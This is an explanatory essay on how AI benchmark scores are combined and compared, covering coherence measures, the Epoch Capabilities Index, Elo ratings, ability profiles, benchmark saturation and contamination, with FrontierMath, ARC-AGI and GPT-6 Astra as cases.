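Coherence is the area under the curve of $M_p$ from $p = -1$ to $p = 1$, divided by the width of that range. A system with the same score on every ability has a flat curve, so its coherence equals its arithmetic mean. If the scores are uneven, the curve drops towards the left and coherence is lower than the arithmetic mean.

Fourati applied the measure to the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' results. GPT-4 had an arithmetic mean of 27% and a coherence score of 7%, while GPT-5 had a mean of 58% and a coherence score of 24%. Fourati concluded that the arithmetic mean overstates progress because high scores in some abilities can offset the absence of others.

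But the 24% depends heavily on how one zero is handled. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which makes the geometric mean zero however good the other nine scores are. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with the equivalent of a 0.0001% score. With that floor and the revised domain scores, which average 57%, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15%. With a floor of 1%, it is 39%. The coherence measure is less sensitive to the floor because it averages over many exponents, but it still rises from about 23% to 36%.

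No realistic test could distinguish between these floors. If a model fails all 100 questions on a memory test, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.0001% would require the model to fail about three million questions without a single success. The low coherence score therefore depends on more precision than the memory test has.

The score also depends on the range of exponents. Averaging only from 0 to 1 would have given GPT-5 a coherence of 46%, and averaging only from −1 to 0 would have given about 1%. Fourati chose the range from −1 to 1 as a compromise between averages that hide severe weaknesses and averages that reduce almost every uneven system's score to zero. That is sensible, but it means GPT-5's 24% is largely the midpoint between a moderate score and one near zero.

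Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three points to 61%, while its coherence would more than double, to about 55%. Fourati sees this as a strength because it directs attention to the main bottleneck. However, about 13 points of the gain in coherence would come from raising the memory score from 0% to 1%, a change the model's users would barely notice.

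The overall score also depends on how abilities are grouped. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing is itself an average of high scores and zeros. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean would bring this domain score almost to zero, and therefore calls the 24% an upper bound. But nearly everyone would score zero on something if abilities were divided finely enough. Most people can't name a musical note by ear, for example, and we don't usually rate their hearing near zero because of it.

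As outside support for coherence, Fourati notes that GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about 10% or 18% depending on the version of the model, are closer to its coherence than to its arithmetic mean. This is weak evidence because the scores depend on how hard the designers made the puzzles. Scores on an easier set would have been closer to the arithmetic mean.

A second trial used 17 published benchmarks and four models. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at every exponent, with a coherence of 67%, but the choice of average changed the order below it. GPT-5.1 had a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (39.7% to 42.3%). The reversal came from one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well a model understands what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude scored 36.2%.

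This could be a serious weakness that the arithmetic mean hid. It could also be a quirk of one test, and a geometric mean gives such quirks a lot of influence because it depends on the ratios between scores. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. That difference affects the geometric mean as much as one between 50% and 80%.

### Does general intelligence require balance?

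Fourati's main argument is that abilities depend on one another. In people, limits on working memory and processing speed can hold back reasoning, and a complex machine is often limited by its weakest component. On this view, a system that can't remember anything or can't see isn't general, however well it does on other abilities.

Abilities do depend on one another, but it doesn't follow that the average should punish weakness more. If poor memory makes a system worse at reasoning, its reasoning score is already lower, so a stricter average penalises the same weakness again. Fourati also cites the finding that people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others, but this pattern needn't hold for machines.

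How much a weakness lowers performance depends on how tasks combine abilities. Suppose the scores of X and Y are their success rates, and half of the tasks in a job need only mathematics while the other half need only memory. X completes 50% of the tasks and Y completes 60%, which are the arithmetic means of their scores. Now suppose every task needs both abilities, and failures in one are independent of failures in the other. X then completes 90% × 10% = 9% of the tasks, and Y completes 60% × 60% = 36%. The square roots of these figures, 30% and 60%, are the geometric means of their scores.

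A third possibility is that a system can do each task with whichever ability it is better at. X then completes 90% of the tasks and Y still completes 60%. This corresponds to the maximum, which the generalised mean approaches as $p$ rises towards infinity. Capability contortions, such as using a long context window in place of memory, work in much the same way. Fourati's range for $p$ stops at 1, so the measure is at its most lenient with the arithmetic mean and leaves out this kind of substitution.

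The strict view still has a good case, because such workarounds can fail on long jobs. For someone hiring an assistant for a year, great skill at mathematics can't make up for poor memory, so a low memory score should count heavily.

Coherence, though, penalizes weak domains too heavily. A system with full marks in nine of the ten domains and zero for storing memories has an arithmetic mean of 90%, which does hide an important weakness. But its coherence is 38%, slightly below that of a system that scores 40% on everything. Few people would consider the second system closer to general intelligence, or would rather have it do their work.

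Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting the arithmetic mean and a coherence measure together. Neither is much use without the individual ability scores. A large gap between the two is a reason to look for a very low score. An evaluator then has to test the system on tasks that need the missing ability to see whether it can work around the weakness. If an ability is indispensable, setting a separate minimum score is a clearer way to require it than changing the exponent.

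### Rankings that change while the models stay the same

GPT-6 Astra's first week shows how much a composite ranking can depend on its components. On 3 September 2026, the model scored 61 on the Intelligence Index. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's launch-day summary, which put it level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위* (Seo, 2026), a South Korean news story about the resulting dispute, reported that this score placed it joint fifth out of 202 models. The ranking had consequences beyond publicity because South Korea's government had used the index when evaluating the country's own models.

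The next day, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, which put Astra four points ahead of Sol. Version 4.3 followed within days. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that by 9 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied for first place at 53, six points ahead of Sol. The two revisions added GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, and Astra led on all three.

Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes. It had been working on the next major version for months, one of the old tests was saturated, and the new version doubled the share of the index based on held-out material. The company also said that it had delayed updates to keep the index stable during major launches. Even so, revising an index just after testing an important model on it invites suspicion, because the evaluator already knows which models the new tests will favour. Publishing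 the new weights before testing the model would remove that suspicion.

Other aggregate scores may also disagree. An index from the research group Epoch AI uses a statistical model instead of fixed weights, and it put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. For software engineering alone, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Fable ahead by 167 to 164.

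Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. Many of the changes were small, and the company reported that an August update to the graders left the rankings largely the same. But scores from different versions aren't comparable. When version 4.0 replaced the previous one, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, though no model had become worse. Version 5 widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from three points to 12. Some of the increase may reflect real weaknesses that the older tests missed, but it isn't evidence that progress in open-weight models had slowed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November.

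A ranking can also change when the tests and weights stay fixed and somebody adds another system. This happens when evaluators average ranks instead of scores, which is tempting because it avoids the problem of scaling. Suppose P beats Q on three tests out of five:

| | Tests 1 to 3 | Tests 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1st | 2nd | 1.4 |
| Q | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |

P is ahead. Now a third system, R, comes last on the first three tests and lands between Q and P on the other two:

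| | Tests 1 to 3 | Tests 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| Q | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| R | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

Q is now ahead of P, although neither has changed and R is the worst of the three. A developer could exploit this by entering a weak model that lowers a rival's rank.

The same thing happens in elections, where voters correspond to tests and candidates to systems. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can avoid every such fault. If the rule always produces a consistent order and respects unanimous preferences, then either irrelevant candidates can affect the result or a single voter decides everything. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) draws on voting theory to propose other ways of ranking systems. It describes the usual mean score as an implicitly utilitarian rule,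 because the mean depends only on the total and not on how the scores are distributed. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) also applies voting theory to benchmarks.

It cites a paper by Zhang and Hardt (2024) whose title calls the trade-off between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks "inherent". The example above illustrates why the two conflict. If P had beaten Q on all five tests, no third system could have reversed their order. The reversal was possible only because the tests ranked P and Q differently, and a benchmark for general intelligence needs varied tests, which will often rank systems differently.

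Averaging scores on fixed scales avoids this problem, because the order of P and Q depends only on their own results. The problem returns if the evaluator rescales each test to run from the worst score to the best. Adding one very weak system can then stretch a test's scale and shrink the differences between the others. Elo ratings also depend on the opponents. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model, so later additions can't change it.

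Other systems can still affect the result when their performance determines which questions are in the test. The hard subset of CritPt consists of the questions that seven particular models didn't solve every time, so using seven other models would have produced a different subset.

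## Placing different benchmarks on one capability scale

Averaging benchmark scores is fair only if every system was tested on the same benchmarks, which becomes impossible over several years. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A saturated benchmark can't separate new models, so evaluators move on to harder ones, on which older models would score too close to zero to be told apart. Few models are tested on both the old and new benchmarks.

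*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. After leaving out models with three or fewer results, it had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or 19%. Averaging each model's available scores would favour models tested on easy benchmarks, so the paper estimated the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Google DeepMind, whose models the index rates, funded the paper, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as an independent product.

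### Linking two benchmarks through one model

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Item response theory uses the same curve for single questions, but here a percentage score on a whole benchmark replaces a right or wrong answer.

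Suppose model A was tested only on an old benchmark, model C only on a new one, and model B on both. For simplicity, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 5 |

B scores 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one, so its capability is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and two units below the new one's. This gives the new benchmark a difficulty of 4. C scores 73% on the new benchmark, which puts its capability one unit higher, at 5. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, about 99% for C on the old benchmark and about 2% for A on the new one.

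The comparison between A and C depends on B. If a poor harness had cut B's score on the new benchmark from 12% to 5%, the benchmark would seem about one unit harder, and C's estimated capability would rise by about one unit even though its score had not changed. The seven-point drop has such a large effect because B is near the bottom of the curve. Near 50%, the same drop would shift the estimate by less than 0.3 units. This is a practical concern because many of the outside results Epoch AI collects come from different harnesses, although it runs its own tests with a consistent setup.

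If the new benchmark's slope were 2, C's estimated capability would be 3.5 instead of 5. With B as the only link, nobody could tell which slope was right, so a real fit needs many models that have each been tested on several benchmarks.

### From raw units to the ECI

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They suggest interpreting differences on the scale by comparing them with the gaps between familiar models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, was about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

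Epoch AI scales the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. Before fitting, it adjusts benchmark scores so that random guessing counts as zero, as its *Included benchmarks* explains. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a score of 25% becomes 0% and 62.5% becomes 50%.

The main difference from an ordinary average is that nobody chooses the benchmarks' weights directly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On the first version of ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it has to gain about 13. If both benchmarks were equally noisy, a score near 50% on ARC-AGI would give about seven times as much information about a model's capability as a similar score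 on WeirdML.

The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. The pool also contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws gets little credit for it.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results regardless of how well a model does.

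### How certain the values are

Ho and colleagues' original error bars showed how far a model's estimated capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they measured sensitivity and didn't give a probability. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit. Álvarez and Barry (2026) justify the switch in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* on the grounds that it gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty.

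The software starts by treating a very wide range of capabilities and difficulties as equally likely. It then generates many complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because more extreme scores provide little information about its capability.

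The table shows some values from 1 September 2026. Their intervals come from the earlier method, in which Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data and refitted the scale.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
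| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

GPT-5.1 has a narrow interval partly because it is close to GPT-5, one of the two models that define the scale. Those two have no interval. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them and tends to widen with distance from them.

The last three intervals overlap almost completely, but this doesn't prove the models are indistinguishable, because some of the uncertainty is about how far the top of the scale lies above GPT-5, and an error there would move all three models together. The Bayesian fit allows a direct comparison. If Claude Fable 5 scored higher than Opus 5 in 700 of 1,000 plausible sets, the probability that it was more capable would be 70%.

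Values can also move after a model's release. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, it was at 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 may have had new test results, but Epoch AI warns that refitting can shift a model's value even when its own data haven't changed. The two leading models are now Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

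### What a point is worth

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues had found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data, which was good evidence that combining benchmarks adds information. A similar comparison would be less convincing today because METR's time horizons are now among the index's inputs.

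The index has also passed a small test of prediction. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of reasoning models that had each set a new record on release, the latest from June 2026. Extending the line to 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, gave a score of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 166. The test wasn't severe, because it covered only one model and the interval was almost nine points wide, but a scale that was mostly noise would be unlikely to show such a steady trend.

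Measuring the speed of progress requires equal intervals on the scale to represent equal gains in capability, while ranking models requires only the correct order. Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, and the best models without reasoning by six. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an online forum, objects that the size of these intervals comes from modelling assumptions.

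The objection is sound. Suppose four successive models have capability values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An analyst could relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 8 and adjust every benchmark's curve to match. The predicted scores and the ranking would stay the same, but steady progress would look like acceleration. The essay also argues that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they test, so the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizons may be a shared artefact.

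Relabelling can't change the order of models, however, and the order supports a real jump. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, from December 2024, scored 142.7, while GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model OpenAI released two months later, scored 137.6. The exact ratio of 14 to six is much less certain, because Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations had an average false-alarm rate of 38% on simulated data with no acceleration.

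### Contests between systems and questions

AGI-Elo, a rating system from 2025, puts test cases and systems on one scale by treating every attempt as a match. The system wins if it solves the test case and loses if it doesn't. Both ratings are then updated, as chess players' ratings are after a game.

*SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on questions about scientific literature, sets out the standard Elo formulas. Applied to a system with rating $R_s$ and a question with rating $R_q$, the expected chance of success is

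$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_q-R_s)/400}}$$

After the match, the system's rating changes by $K(S-P)$, where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $K$ sets how much one result counts. The question's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A system rated 1,600 has a 76% chance of solving a question rated 1,400. With $K = 32$, solving it raises the system's rating by about eight points, and failing lowers it by about 24.

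This is nearly the same curve as the ECI's, but applied to single questions, with the same slope for all of them. Rating the questions lets an evaluator count how many are rated above the best system, which shows what is left to achieve. But using a single slope makes faulty questions hard to spot. If a question's answer key is wrong and every system "fails" it, its rating keeps rising and it looks extremely difficult.

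*SciArena* notes that Elo ratings updated after every match also depend on the order of the matches. For example, if a system and two questions all start at 1,500, the system ends at 1,499.3 when it solves one question and then fails the other, but at 1,500.7 when the failure comes first. The difference is tiny here, but there is no reason to accept it when a test has a fixed set of results, because fitting all the ratings together removes it.

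### Is one number enough?

Both methods give each system a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can cleanly capture what AI models can do, and say they chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative. It was mostly informative. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation in scores on average, and on those with more than 40 it explained 81%. These figures seem to describe scores already used to fit the formula, so they may make it look more accurate than it is.

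Some of the remaining variation is related to which company made the model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models largely showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different abilities.

Researchers can look for such patterns across all the benchmarks at once with factor analysis, the statistical method behind the human ability domains in core task suites. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. With ten benchmarks, one component would explain all the variance if the scores were perfectly correlated, while each component would explain about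 a tenth if the scores were uncorrelated and varied equally.

Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Burnham, which used essentially the same data source as their paper and found that two components explained most of the variance. The larger one roughly matched the capability score in Ho and colleagues' paper, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

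How much a single capability score explains depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose general capability has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, and specialisation in a given field has a standard deviation of 3. General capability then explains 225/(225 + 9), or 96%, of the variance in that field. If the standard deviation of general capability is only 2 points among the leading models, it explains just 4/(4 + 9), or 31%, of the variance among them, although neither the models nor the tests have changed. The models in Epoch AI's September data ranged from 54 to 162, so a high figure for the full set is of little help in choosing among the best few.

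Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope but recalculates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 for mathematics, four points above its general ECI, so its mathematics scores are what one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. These values can't show whether AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch AI scales every field to the same overall pace.

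### Why scores rise together

Test scores can rise and fall together without one underlying ability driving them all. Among children aged five to 15, for example, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Model size and training compute could have a similar effect on AI test scores. A larger model trained on more text may get better at chess, French and tax law separately, without any of these skills helping the others.

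Epoch AI's data suggest that scale has a strong effect. The Qwen2.5-Coder models come from one family and differ mainly in size, and their ECI values rise at every step:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 87 | 102 | 107 | 113 | 116 | 119 |

Similarly, Ho and colleagues found that in three families of Meta's Llama models, using ten times the compute with the same training recipe added about 0.3 to 0.5 units of capability. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was 1.05 units. This is consistent with Kearns's finding that the main factor in leaderboard scores was largely a proxy for model size.

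Shared training data is another possible cause. If companies train their models on much the same websites, a better collection of text can raise scores in many subjects at once. Optimising models for the tests themselves can have the same effect. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index overestimates those models' capabilities.

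A common ability could still exist, and scale might raise scores across benchmarks by producing one. Correlations across models can't settle this, but experiments could. A researcher could compare models of the same size to see whether their scores still rise together, or train a model further on one skill to see whether unrelated skills improve.

One number is a reasonable summary of progress over many years, almost regardless of why benchmark scores correlate. The reason matters when someone builds a model in a new way. If scores rise together only because companies scale up everything at once, a model trained intensively on mathematics could be an exception, and its high mathematics scores would be little evidence of its other abilities.

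### Profiles of demands and abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, score each model on 18 scales instead of giving it a single number, and they describe what each question demands on the same scales. They argue that the results of item response theory and factor analysis are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks are in the sample.

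Eleven of the scales are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. A rubric defines the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

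The last two scales rate other features that affect a question's difficulty, namely how unusual it is and its volume. A common question may be easier because a model has memorised it. Volume matters because if an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only when all ten are right, a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time passes about 60% of such exercises, which understates its skill at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues separately rate how easy an answer is to guess.

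A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models from three families. For each model and scale, they plotted how success changed as demand rose and summarised the curve as an ability level.

A single number can hide the weakness that makes a system fail a question. In their example, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Comparing averages would predict success, because the system's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25. The full profile predicts failure, because the question needs level 4 on the second ability and the system has level 2. The profile also shows which ability the system would have to improve.

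Profiles can also expose weak benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks did not test the full range of the ability they were supposed to measure, or also required other abilities. These findings diagnose poor construct validity more specifically than a low correlation with another test does.

The models' profiles suggest that progress has more than one cause. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Quantitative and logical reasoning, learning and abstraction, and social understanding improved in models that reason at length before answering. Developers can therefore raise some abilities more than others, although three model families are a small sample for a general rule.

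Predicting success on individual questions is a more demanding test of the profiles. An average score can't distinguish between questions, so DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam gives the same estimate for the easiest question as for the hardest. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each model to estimate from a question's demand levels whether the model would succeed. These predictors did better than methods based on numerical representations of the question's text or on fine-tuned language models. The advantage was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks, where predictions are most useful.

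Because the levels come from rubrics, testing a new model doesn't change the profiles of earlier ones, whereas with the ECI it can change earlier models' scores. The levels still depend on the rater. Zhou and colleagues checked the language model's ratings against human ones, but another rater might be stricter. *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of benchmark questions, used GPT-4o for its ratings. The scales have no maximum, but any fixed set of questions can become too easy for the best models.

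Profiles might help explain why models fall short on real work, which an ECI value can't show. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff. Hong later tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and no model met its standard for an employee. Rating the tasks by their demands and comparing those demands with each model's abilities would be a way to find out what the two leading models lacked.

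## Risks of relying on a single benchmark

Companies, journalists and buyers often judge a model by one hard benchmark because profiles and combined indexes take effort to build and explain. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. All three results are genuine, but each can mislead a reader who sees no other results.

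### A test that lasted 14 months

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians created it in 2024 because older tests such as GSM8K could no longer clearly distinguish the leading models. At first, those models solved less than 2% of it. As reasoning models improved, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdocs. Each author spent a few weeks on a short research project, then condensed the result into a question whose answer software can check.

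When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved.

Epoch AI keeps 41 of the current problems private, so Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 right answers and Claude Fable 5's 90.2% to 37. A better model can now beat Astra by only one problem, so Tier 4 can't show whether next year's model is slightly or vastly better at mathematics.

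A saturated benchmark is also a poor measure of how much of the subject is left. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. This score can also mislead, because Bloom chose the problems from a list of 652 partly for their difficulty. When most systems score near zero, a benchmark distinguishes them as poorly as when they all score near 100%.

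The speed of the rise from 5% to 97.6% is hard to interpret because the test changed along the way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a flawless solver would have scored 62% on the old version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, models had also been allowed ten times as many tokens per problem since November 2025.

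Most of the progress is real, since correcting for the faults would raise the starting score from 5% to about 8% at most. The revision matters more for recent comparisons. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the new one, but some of that gap comes from repairs to the test. Nobody had much reason to suspect the answer key while the best models were failing nearly every problem. OpenAI noticed the number of errors while testing its models, and Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag doubtful problems for mathematicians to review.

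### Questions the model may have seen

A model may also score well on a benchmark because it read the solutions during training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's ExploitBench score fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. People publish detailed accounts of old software flaws, sometimes with working attacks, and Astra's training data may have included them. The fall can't be attributed to memorisation alone, because the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. But 39% is the better starting point for estimating how the model would do against flaws that nobody has described.

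Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on problems its developer has seen with its scores on problems the developer hasn't seen. FrontierMath allows this comparison because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held out, which is the opposite of the pattern contamination would produce.

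This is only mildly reassuring. Epoch AI found that even the 30-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant. With so few problems, a leak that raised scores by ten points would almost certainly go unnoticed.

### Practising for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A developer can also raise a model's score without seeing any of the secret questions, by training it on enormous numbers of similar ones. This is best documented for the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

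Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. The ARC Prize Foundation says the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Such programs dominated for another three years. During the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The breakthrough was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its model's weights using the examples in each new puzzle before answering.

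ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but rules that had several steps, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The best competition entry that year scored 24.03%. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, as Faisal reports. Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

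By late 2025, ARC Prize suspected that commercial models had been trained on ARC-style puzzles. It shows people the puzzle grids in colour, with green for 3 and magenta for 6, but gives language models only rows of digits. ARC Prize (2025) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model's reasoning still matched the digits to the right colours, referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", so it must have recognised the puzzles from the arrangement of the digits.

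That is strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. The public puzzles use the same colours as the secret ones and anyone may train on them, so this isn't evidence that the secret puzzles had leaked. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether this training was deliberate or exactly how much it helped.

The Foundation describes how such practice could work. A developer asks a model to write new puzzles and solve them, keeps the solutions that a program confirms, trains the model on the reasoning that led to them, and repeats the process. If every secret puzzle combined two of 50 basic operations, there would be 1,225 possible pairs, and a million generated puzzles would cover each pair about 800 times. Hardly any of the secret puzzles would then need a new idea, even though the puzzles themselves would be new. Keeping questions secret prevents a developer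 from training a model on those particular questions, but not on others of the same type. The Foundation therefore concludes that secret tasks have to differ in kind from the public examples.

Practice is only one possible reason for the jump from 24% to 91.25%. The 2025 winners used a model with four billion parameters, while Frieder's 2026 entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, used a compressed version of a model with 176 billion. Several agents separately wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another component inspected their work and revised the answers. A much stronger model and a better method could explain much of the improvement.

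Some smaller entries suggest that a system can also score fairly well with only narrow skill. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. This is higher than the winning score of 2025, although on a different set of puzzles, and a model that small is unlikely to be useful for much else. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, reached 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles without a neural network.

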